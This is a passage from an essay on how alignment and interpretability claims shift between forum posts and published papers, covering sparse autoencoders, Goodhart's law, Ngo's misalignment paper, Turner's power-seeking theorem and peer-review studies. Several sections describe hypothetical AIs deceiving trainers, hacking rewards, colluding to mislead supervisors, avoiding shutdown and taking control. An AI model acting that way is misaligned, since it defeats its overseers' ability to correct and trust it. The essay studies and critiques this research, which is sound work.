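Researchers soon tested the broader hopes for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the method produced features that automated scoring rated as interpretable even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This held across model sizes and layers. Cunningham and colleagues had used random directions in a trained network as a baseline, but had not tested one with random weights.

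This result makes a high score much weaker evidence that the features reflect something the model learned, because some of the structure may come from the input text. It doesn't affect the comparison with other methods.

Doubts about a definite set of features have also grown. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose subtitle is a question about whether the method beats random baselines, cites two papers whose titles state their findings: *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* and *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. Both findings are evidence against the idea that the method recovers a language model's true features, though not against Conjecture's claim about toy data. Another 2026 paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, questions the tests used to evaluate the method.

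The best-known practical test came from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that includes Nanda. In a March 2025 research post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. They expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

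The restricted probes did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations. The features did help the DeepMind team find accidental patterns in its dataset, but the team thought it could probably have found these by simpler means. It noted that three other groups had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering (the *AxBench* comparison). The team decided to give the method lower priority. It called its own probing result "disheartening" but not enough to justify that decision without the other groups' results.

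Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiment didn't test what the team thought it did. Marks thought that even a perfect dictionary of a model's features might not give better probes, and that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. A team member replied that the problem was that failures had accumulated, and that good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if the method worked as well as people had hoped. The team member also thought the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

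Marks seems right about this one experiment. The 2023 abstract makes no claim about detecting harmful requests, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the DeepMind team was mainly deciding whether to keep investing in the method, not disputing the abstract, and for that decision people's hopes for the method mattered more than the published claim. Marks later agreed that people who had seen the method as a route to a complete and accurate account of a model "probably do have a big update to make".

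### Whether hedging corrects claims or hides beliefs

Hedges in papers have two common explanations. Authors may hedge to avoid claiming more than they know, or they may still believe the bolder version but have learned not to write it down. Both explanations have some support in these projects.

The change from "asserts" to "can claim" in the emergent misalignment papers is a correction, since most answers were not misaligned. The activation addition team also made a correction when it changed "preserving" to "sometimes preserving", which matched its new fluency scores. Conjecture gave reasons for its doubts about the language model, and they turned out to be well founded. Sharkey wrote in a later review of the report that the language model results were underwhelming and that the autoencoders were probably undertrained.

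The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper provides the strongest case that hedging hides beliefs. Its abstract ends by suggesting that the method "may serve as a foundation" for future work, which nobody could disprove. About eighteen months later, Smith and colleagues wrote that the field's large investment had been most justified by the hope that the method would be "incredibly transformative". Many researchers were evidently acting on a much stronger claim than the abstract's. Because the abstract didn't state that claim, nobody had to say what would count as failure, and Smith and colleagues had to devise a test themselves.

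"Hides" is a bit unfair, though. The paper's conclusion discusses the "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features and so guaranteeing that it won't do anything dangerous, and expresses the hope that the paper's techniques are a step towards it. "Dream" was an accurate label, and the belief was easy to find for anyone who read to the end, though few people read that far.

Underclaiming also hurts readers, mainly outsiders. Someone who works with the authors can ask what they expect to happen, but a company deciding whether to test its finetuned models for emergent misalignment may have only the paper or the news release, and "may generalize" doesn't help it decide. A rate for a named model on a named set of questions would help more, even if the authors aren't sure it applies elsewhere. Unsure authors can usually help readers more by narrowing a claim's scope than by weakening its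 verb.

Sincere hedges don't always work. Sharkey regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features because many people seemed to read too much into it "despite all the qualifications". Sharkey thought the team could have avoided this by leaving out either the number or the language model results. Leaving out the number seems better, since the results might have helped others. Sharkey estimated that the report sped up this area of research by between 0.1 and 4 months, and thought this partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy work. The team could have reported that even its largest dictionary had no dead neurons and listed the possible reasons, without estimating how many features the model had.

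## Arguments and theorems: what changes when there is no experiment to add

Research on activation addition, grokking and sparse autoencoders involved measurements, so a sceptical reader could ask for another baseline or ablation. Some alignment research instead presents a list of failure types, a forecast about future AI or a theorem. Nobody can test these against a rival on the same prompts, so reviewers have to judge them in other ways.

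### What reviewers ask for instead

Reviewers ask for definitions, so that readers can tell which cases count. If an author predicts that AI systems will pursue "goals" of their own, a reviewer will want to know what must be true of a system for it to have a goal. Reviewers also ask for links to existing literature, because economists or statisticians may have made the same point decades ago under another name. For mathematical results, they ask for the assumptions, and on the NeurIPS checklist authors report whether they have stated every assumption and given a complete proof. Finally, reviewers want examples showing that the idea applies to real systems.

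A baseline can show that a method doesn't work. Requests for definitions, examples or stated assumptions rarely expose a false claim so directly. A precise definition can still miss what people were worried about, and one example shows only that something can happen. Stated assumptions come closest to a baseline, because readers can check whether the assumptions hold in the case they care about, but only if they read that far.

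### Goodhart's law: four types become a longer classification

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a taxonomy of Goodhart's law on the forums at the end of 2017. He argued that a measure can fail in at least four ways when someone optimises for it, though people often quote the law as if it described one problem. Commenters helped find basketball examples of these failures.

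| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score | Height helps in basketball, but the tallest player isn't the best |
| Causal | Raising the measure does nothing for the goal, because the measure doesn't cause it | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
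| Adversarial | Other people learn what the measure is and game it | Players lie about their height |

The post gives simple mathematical models for the types. In the regressional one, the measure $U$ is the true goal $V$ plus some noise $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

A candidate with a very high $U$ probably has both a high $V$ and a lucky $X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a candidate who scores 10 points above average has an expected $V$ only 5 points above average. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, but the result will disappoint anyone who expected $V$ to be as high as the score.

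In the extremal model, more selection makes the result worse. Garrabrant imagined $U$ and $V$ as correlated, but with every possible point inside a circle. Choosing the highest $U$ from a small sample tends to give a high $V$ too. But in an enormous sample, the point with the highest $U$ will be near the right-hand edge of the circle, where $V$ is about zero.

Garrabrant also suggested remedies. Someone facing regressional error can choose with one measure and estimate how good the choice is with another whose errors are independent. For extremal failures, it helps to settle for a high score within the familiar range. For adversarial failures, an employer can keep a measure secret from employees, but Garrabrant doubted that this would work against a superintelligent adversary and had no good plan for that case. The adversarial type also covered the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves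 well until it has enough power to pursue its own goals.

David Manheim, who had written about Goodhart's law before, commented that only the adversarial type was what Goodhart might have meant, and that its dynamics were more complicated than the post allowed. He and Garrabrant then wrote the paper together. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credited Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy in more detail. Turning the post into a paper took about a hundred hours, some of which they spent on the points where Manheim disagreed.

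*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) keeps the four types and adds formal definitions, causal diagrams and subtypes. The adversarial type now includes Campbell's law, a related idea from social science that people corrupt the indicators they are judged by, as when schools teach to the test. It also includes cobra effects, named after a story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. These additions link the taxonomy to literature that forum readers might not have known. Manheim and Garrabrant listed the preprint under finance and statistics as well as AI, and revised it three times in its first year.

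The paper leaves out the remedies and the treacherous turn. A manager who reads it can identify what is wrong with a bonus scheme but has to find the forum post for advice on fixing it. Omitting the treacherous turn is odder, because Manheim and Garrabrant claim in the abstract that these effects are "especially critical" for AI, given its greater power to optimise, and this is the example that would worry alignment researchers most. arXiv lists no journal or conference for the paper, so there is no sign that a reviewer demanded the cut. Manheim and Garrabrant may have thought that economists would find the example strange.

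More formality didn't settle whether these were the right categories. One forum reader objected that a definition of Goodhart's law broad enough to include regressional error covers almost everything, and that the adversarial type depends on agents with aims while the others are statistical. The paper's conclusion, which MIRI quotes, describes the subject as "simple statistical misalignments", a description that fits the cobra breeders poorly. Readers also can't work out from a classification how much optimisation is too much. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes later attempts to separate the cases where optimising a stand-in measure helps the real goal from those where it harms it.

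The paper has the same "(at least) four" mechanisms as the post and more categories, so its claim is no narrower. It includes less advice about what to do.

### Ngo's case for risk: from a sequence to a position paper

Richard Ngo had a harder audience to persuade. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) is a sequence of forum posts totalling about 15,000 words. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. The argument has four premises: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, it will pursue large-scale goals of its own, those goals will conflict with what people want, and it will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo began by summarising other people's arguments but found that the report increasingly represented only Ngo's own views.

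Two years later, Ngo rewrote the case for machine learning researchers in *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* (2022), which describes how an AGI might go wrong in three phases of training. It first learns a mixture of good and bad goals, then comes to understand how people are training it and learns to deceive them, and finally becomes too capable for them to supervise. Ngo put the report on arXiv at about the same time, as *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. Sören Mindermann and Lawrence Chan, who had also helped turn the grokking post into a paper, joined as co-authors for later versions. ICLR published the paper in 2024.

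#### The forecast in the abstract and in the text

The abstract became more cautious with almost every version.

| Version | What AGIs will do | When AGI may surpass people |
|---|---|---|
| Post and first arXiv version, 2022 | They "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | "Within the coming decades" |
| Intermediate arXiv version | There is "a case for expecting" that they "could learn to" do so | "Within the coming decades" |
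| Fifth arXiv version, September 2023 | They "could learn to" pursue goals that conflict with human interests | "In coming decades" |
| ICLR version, 2024 | "Hypothetical" AGI systems "could learn to act deceptively" and pursue misaligned goals | "In coming years or decades" |

The change from "will likely" to "could" matters most, because if every AGI turned out well, that would count against the first wording but not the second. The intermediate abstract by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) seems to mix the two, since it makes a case for expecting that something *could* happen, which is a strange thing to need. The claim about timing is the only one that became bolder.

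The text of the conference paper is less cautious than its abstract. In the introduction to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) write that AGIs trained on human feedback "will likely" learn to plan towards misaligned goals. They repeat "will likely" when they later sum up that part of the argument, but use "may" in the conclusion. They evidently still found the outcome probable, so citing the abstract for a mere possibility understates their view.

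The post also cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2059. The main text of the ICLR paper includes no such date, and the argument doesn't depend on one.

#### Sharper definitions

The clearest improvement is in what the authors mean by a goal. In the 2022 post, a network's goals are the outcomes that it "robustly represents as having high value". This leaves a lot open, as Ngo acknowledged. In the fifth arXiv version, Ngo and colleagues describe a network as planning towards goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The ICLR version splits this into three conditions:

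1. The network represents features of its environment that its behaviour could influence.
2. It represents predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes.
3. It consistently uses both to choose actions that it expects to produce some favoured outcomes.

An interpretability researcher could look for each of these separately, and a network might meet the first two but not the third. The definition makes it clearer what evidence would bear on the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true.

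The paper also states its assumptions more prominently. It assumes that developers pretrain one large model on existing data, finetune it with human feedback and stop training when they release it. The paper says a similar analysis should apply to other methods but leaves them out of scope. A critic can therefore accept the argument but deny that anyone will build AGI this way.

The paper replaces the three phases with three factors that contribute to the danger: reward hacking by models that understand their situation, misaligned goals, and power-seeking. A diagram shows how they feed into one another. (*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how developers give it.) This change usefully weakens the forecast, because an AI can develop these problems in a different order, or only some of them, without refuting the paper.

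#### The experiments that a position paper added

Much of the evidence in the post came from toy problems. Developers had used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Ngo also asked GPT-3 to say when people first landed on the Moon, supposing that a conspiracy theorist would score the answer. GPT-3 chose the answer that people had never landed there.

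The conference paper has many more studies of language models, as well as two original tests of GPT-4. In the first, GPT-4 got 85% on questions about its own design and training, where earlier researchers had found inconclusive results with other models. In the second, it classified news articles with 100% accuracy by whether they could have been in its training data. Without explicit dates, it used other clues, such as a person having changed jobs.

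Even here, Ngo and colleagues found something to measure, but their tests address only a precondition of the argument. A model can't behave well in training and badly afterwards unless it can tell the two apart. GPT-4 could do something similar, though they note that they tested only whether it could spot text from outside its original training data. Neither result shows that a model would use this ability to deceive anyone. The main text also omits the score that guessing would have produced, a baseline that a reviewer would expect in an experimental paper.

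The ICLR version acknowledges that its contribution is mostly conceptual analysis, which it describes as typical of the conference's position papers. The comment refers to "this reviewed manuscript" and isn't in the September 2023 version, so it was probably added to tell reviewers which standard to apply. The paper also cites Ngo's 2020 sequence as an example of writing that treats the subject "very informally" and hardly engages with deep learning research.

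#### What moved to the appendix

The post discusses how AGIs might take control. Ngo was most worried that they would develop new technology much faster than people could, and compared the result to modern soldiers facing a historical army. The post also argues that no known government policy could plausibly stop the release of misaligned AGIs. In the ICLR paper, the routes to control are in Appendix C and the research directions are in Appendix B. The main text calls releasing power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk whether or not anyone can predict their strategies. That may be right, but sceptics often ask first how AGIs would take control, and the main text no longer explains this.

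A later arXiv revision, which includes evidence up to early 2025, moves the section on gaining control back into the main text, along with the argument that AGIs might collude to mislead their supervisors. A commenter had complained in 2022 that this argument was confined to a footnote even though a whole section depended on it. The revision also accidentally drops the "not" from the ICLR version's heading that greater capability "does not guarantee aligned goals", although the paragraph under it still supports the original wording.

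One forum reviewer thought that both the post and the paper were worse than the 2020 sequence, though still among the best introductions to the subject. Ngo disagreed, saying the newer version "gets closer to concepts that might actually be investigated directly". The definition of a goal supports Ngo's view. The sequence's four premises are probably still easier to follow for someone who wants to know why anyone worries about AGI. According to a comment under the post, the paper was the first general case for misalignment as an existential risk to get into a major machine learning conference.

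### The power-seeking theorem

Part of Ngo's argument depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Whether an AI wants to fetch coffee, cure cancer or count grains of sand, it can't do so if someone switches it off. Alexander Turner, who later led the activation addition project, set out to turn this idea into mathematics.

Turner wrote about power-seeking in a series of forum posts from 2019 onwards. The posts included a broad conjecture that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe when an agent pursues them optimally, because gaining power helps the agent achieve them. The first preprint was titled "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power", and NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 as "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The paper proves theorems about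 policies but does not prove the conjecture about catastrophe.

#### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts in a room with an off switch and a door. If it presses the switch, it stays off forever. The door leads to a corridor with three more rooms, A, B and C, and the agent can choose one and stay there. The four endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The agent is patient, so it cares only about the reward it ends up with.

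There are 24 ways to hand out the rewards. In six of them, being off gets the 4, so the best policy is to press the switch. In the other 18, the best ending is in one of the rooms, so the best policy is to go through the door. Three quarters of the reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid being switched off, although none of them includes a term for survival.

The proof generalises a simple swap. If a reward function makes "off" the best ending, exchanging the rewards for "off" and room A produces a reward function that favours the door. Each reward function that favours the switch therefore has a matching one that favours the door, and swaps with rooms B and C produce more.

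Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onwards. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the reward for the state itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each ending has a random reward between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. "Seeking power" in the theorem means moving to states like the corridor.

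#### The assumptions

The result depends on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which is the best possible one for its reward function.
- "Most" reward functions means at least half of the versions that one can make by shuffling the rewards among the states, with each version counting equally.
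- The environment has a suitable symmetry, so that the options behind one choice include a copy of those behind the other.
- For the result about reaching a larger set of endings, the agent maximises its average reward in the long run. The "farsighted" of the old title is still needed here.

The agent in the example has no instinct to seek power. It goes through the door because most of the possible rewards are on the other side. The theorem therefore answers a common objection to worries about AI, which is that people seek power because evolution gave them the instinct, and that a machine would lack it unless someone built it in.

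But the proof doesn't show that the AI systems people train will tend to seek power. Developers choose rewards rather than shuffling them at random. If they want an agent that switches itself off, they can give that ending the 4, and an optimal agent will press the switch every time. The theorem only compares how many reward functions make each choice optimal. To forecast behavior from it, one would need to know which reward functions developers will use and whether training produces anything close to an optimal policy.

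The word "power" can also mislead readers, because the agent in the example gains no control over anyone. It keeps its options open. That could threaten people if those options included their resources, but whether it does depends on the environment and needs a separate argument.

#### What Turner said later

Turner has since said that people read too much into the result. Some of the reasons were already clear in a NeurIPS 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli. In the abstract, they point out that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more outcomes require staying switched on than switching off, most settings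 will lead it to stay on. The new result covers many more kinds of agent, but it is still a count of possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers will choose.

Turner's more basic objection, made in the 2022 forum post *Reward is not the optimization target*, was that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and the network needn't end up pursuing it. If so, even a correct theorem about policies that maximise reward may reveal little about trained networks. In 2024, Turner criticised a related argument that trained models will probably scheme against people because more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. In Turner's view, counting possible goals gives no evidence about which ones training will produce.

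The theorem itself still holds. Turner objects to the step from the theorem to a prediction, and anyone who had read the assumptions closely in 2021 could have raised the same objection then. The title made that step easy to miss. "Optimal", "tend" and "power" have technical meanings in the paper, but a reader who sees only the title will give them their ordinary meanings, so it will sound like a forecast about capable machines.

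#### How Ngo's versions cite the theorem

Ngo's successive versions describe the theorem more exactly instead of simply repeating the broad claim, although they cite it for a conclusion that it doesn't prove. In the 2022 post, Ngo credits Turner and colleagues with a formal version of the intuition that gaining power helps with many different goals. Ngo then concludes that superhuman AGIs will probably discover ways of seeking power that disempower people. In the ICLR version, Ngo and colleagues write that the theorem concerns "optimal policies for random reward functions" and mention the later extension to some policies that aren't optimal. The 2025 revision adds that the theorem holds for a wide class of environments.

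The argument around the citation hardly changed. The ICLR paper still presents the theorem as a formal statement of instrumental convergence, although the general idea was never limited to optimal policies or random rewards. A careful reader can see the difference from the paper's next sentence, but someone skimming for support will probably think that mathematicians have proved the general idea.

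The evidence listed after the theorem is more relevant to trained models because it comes from them. Ngo and colleagues cite one study in which language models finetuned to maximise their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions, and another in which larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed more desire to acquire resources and protect their goals. Choices in a game and stated desires are both imperfect guides to what a model would do in the world.

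## What peer review catches and what it misses

It is hard to tell from a single project what its reviewers contributed, because authors also revise on their own, take advice from colleagues and read comments, and few papers record which change came from whom. Nanda thought academic review had improved the grokking paper, but gave most of the credit to a co-author. Researchers have looked for the effects of review in larger samples, though many of these come from biology and medicine.

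### How often conclusions change before publication

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 biomedical preprints with the journal articles they became. All the articles had come out by the end of April 2020, and almost half were about COVID-19. Four annotators marked each change of meaning in the abstracts and graded how much it mattered.

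| Change in the abstract | Other topics (97 pairs) | COVID-19 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 36% | 24% |
| A main conclusion slightly altered, softened or strengthened | 57% | 59% |
| A main conclusion clearly changed | 7% | 17% |

Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version, and the most common change was an added finding. About 23% of the articles gained or lost significant content in their figures and tables, so most authors seem to have added little new experimental work.

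*Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication* (2026), a much larger study covering 72,644 biomedical preprints, found similar figures. It used a language model to extract the primary claim from the preprint and published versions of each abstract. The claim was the same in 39.8% of pairs, slightly different in 50.0% and substantially different in 10.2%. Claims became more cautious in 8.4% of pairs and more confident in 4.2%.

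That last comparison would be the best available evidence on whether publication makes authors hedge, but it is shaky. A reviewer on PREreview noted that human experts found a shift in caution in 11.1% of the 470 test pairs, while the model flagged one in 25.5%. Another PREreview reviewer complained that the title and abstract don't make clear that the study compared only abstracts.

In *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, Malički, Jerončić and colleagues gathered 67 studies of such differences, published between 1978 and 2024. Titles, author lists, conflict-of-interest statements and numerical results changed most often, and conclusions changed least.

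These findings don't isolate the effect of peer review. Brierley et al. stress that the changes they found could have come from colleagues' advice or the preprint authors' own second thoughts. Some authors posted their preprints only after a first round of review. The sample also leaves out preprints that no journal had published, which may have the most to correct.

The figures may not carry over to machine learning either. Almost two thirds of the studies that Malički and colleagues found dealt only with health research, and their list of disciplines doesn't include computer science. A medical team can rarely repeat a trial when a reviewer asks, but a machine learning team can often run another baseline within days. One new baseline can overturn a claim that a method is the best. Main claims may therefore change more often in machine learning, though that is a guess.

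Measuring what peer review changes requires arXiv versions posted before review. A study by Klein and colleagues concluded that papers change very little between preprint and publication. But its main analysis used the final arXiv versions, most of which had already been through peer review, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *A comment on Klein et al's comparing articles to preprints* (2018).

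No study seems to have compared research posts with the papers that grew out of them. Cases like activation addition and grokking can't substitute for one, because people notice them partly for how much they changed.

### What reviewers ask for and how scores move

The best data on peer review in machine learning come from ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. OpenReview overwrites a score when the reviewer changes it, so Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues saved the scores before and after the rebuttals. Their paper, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), covers about 19,000 papers and 75,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences.

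One study used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed for a sample of 4,000 papers. Complaints about novelty had the strongest link to a paper's score, followed by complaints about experiments. On novelty, reviewers most often objected that the work overlapped with earlier research or had no clear contribution. On experiments, they objected to weak or missing baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and results that would be hard to reproduce.

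A reviewer can spot nearly all of these problems by reading the paper. Wrong baseline numbers and alternative explanations that would fit the same results are much harder to spot.

Most reviewers don't change their scores after the rebuttal. In 2025 they left 75% of scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered about 1%. Most papers have four reviews, though, so about half of all papers ended up with a higher average. The most common change was from 5 to 6, the two scores on either side of the borderline.

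Papers whose average score rose were accepted 56% of the time, compared with 8% for those whose average stayed the same. This comparison overstates the effect of rebuttals, because the papers that rose had also started nearly a point higher. Still, ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, and almost a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards.

Replies that supported a clarification with evidence tended to go with higher scores, while vague defences tended to go with unchanged scores. But a bare statement of agreement or disagreement was linked to higher scores nearly as strongly as evidence was, and both estimates are noisy. The other reviewers' scores predicted a change in a reviewer's score much better than any type of reply did. Reviewers' scores also converged after the rebuttals, most of all on the papers ICLR chose for talks. Other reviewers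 probably persuaded some of them more than the authors did, though Kargaran and colleagues can't separate the two influences with their data.

They classified what authors argued, but didn't count the experiments authors added or check whether any main claim changed. Someone could do both, since ICLR keeps the earlier PDFs public.

### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

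| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the results | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts 22.7% of papers by lottery. They then disagree whenever one draws "accept" and the other "reject", which happens with probability

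$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 0.351$$

Other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, but the committees still did better than a lottery. Papers accepted by one committee were more than three times as likely as rejected papers to be accepted by the other.

Rejection is weaker evidence against a paper than many authors fear. Rejected teams can also resubmit, which makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality. A borderline paper with an even chance at each attempt has a seven in eight chance of getting in within three attempts.

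The committees were even less consistent in choosing papers for talks or spotlights. In 2021, one chose 29 of the duplicated papers, the other chose 25, and they agreed on three. ICLR may be more consistent than NeurIPS was, but the grokking paper's spotlight is at most slight evidence that its claims are stronger than those of an ordinary accepted paper.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Seven years later, the scores of rejected papers correlated with their citation counts, but the scores of accepted papers didn't. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention, however, and a paper with a mistaken claim can still be cited often.

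The 2021 experiment also gives a rough idea of how often reviewers miss serious errors. In many of the split decisions, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related prior work that the other had overlooked. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee wanted to accept, the organisers rejected four because of a fatal flaw, including one that a committee had picked as a spotlight. The true number of fatal flaws is presumably higher, because this count leaves out any that both committees missed.

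Authors in the experiment were supposed to answer both sets of reviews, but some put their effort into the copy of their paper with the better scores. This may have made the committees disagree more than they otherwise would have.

### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

A dispute about small neural networks shows the kind of error reviewers can miss even when a paper includes the ablations they usually ask for.

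In mathematics, a *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group, since two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as some single shuffle. Adding hours on a clock also forms a group, so shuffles were a natural next step after the grokking work. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle with the same effect.

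They proposed that the networks use *representations*. A representation gives each shuffle a matrix, or square grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, a network handles shuffles $a$ and $b$ in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. It multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the combined shuffle.
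3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the same wave as in the Clock algorithm. The proposal therefore extended Nanda's earlier result to every finite group.

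ICML accepted the paper, and its evidence looked strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and the team could extract the matrix of the combined shuffle from the network's neurons. When they deleted the neural activity corresponding to the main representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two types of network.

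In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and concluded instead that neurons sort the shuffles into classes called *cosets*. One coset contains every shuffle that moves the top card to the bottom.

Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. The first shuffle moves the top card to some position, and the second moves the card from some position to the bottom. The top card ends up at the bottom only if those positions match. The neuron can check this by assigning the five positions the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the second shuffle's number from the first's. If the result is zero, the positions match.

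These neurons output zero for any negative sum, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch the remaining mismatches. When either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the top card to the bottom. With enough neurons like these, only one shuffle is left, and the network never has to multiply matrices.

| Evidence | Representation account | Coset account |
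|---|---|---|
| Output scores follow the pattern of a representation | Predicts it | Also predicts it, because counting shared cosets gives a similar pattern |
| Deleting the relevant parts ruins performance | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Each neuron's inputs take only a few values, one per coset | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |
| Loss falls if neurons turn negative sums positive instead of into zero | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |
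| The network stores and multiplies matrices | Chughtai and colleagues reported it | Stander and colleagues found it only for whether a shuffle is odd or even |

Stander and colleagues checked 228 networks and found that more than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, which was usually extreme. When they let neurons turn negative sums positive, the average loss for shuffles of five cards fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This makes sense if one neuron can now do what used to take two.

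The ablations in the 2023 paper were sound, but they couldn't show which of the two accounts was right, because both predict that deleting those parts will break the network. A reviewer would have needed a rival explanation to object, and nobody had published one for these networks. Stander's team wrote that it took "extensive effort" to work out why their conclusions differed from the paper's. Chughtai and Nanda, who had co-written the 2023 paper, both helped them. Chughtai discussed the project with them, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of giving offence.

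### Attempts to reconcile them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Every network they examined had both properties.

They used geometry to explain the overlap. With five cards, each card can be matched to one of five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The matrices of the main representation rearrange these points just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. A neuron measures where the points lie along one direction, so its numbers come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They take only a few values, as Stander and colleagues observed, because there are only five points.

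This also explained why networks in the 2023 paper learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common one needs only five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and at least 100.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning each into a mathematical guarantee of a network's accuracy. Trying every pair of shuffles gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should provide a shortcut. For 45 of 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. The coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. They warned that this doesn't refute the coset explanation, because they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

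Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe and got results in the same direction. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they first seemed. Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of the networks they had trained.

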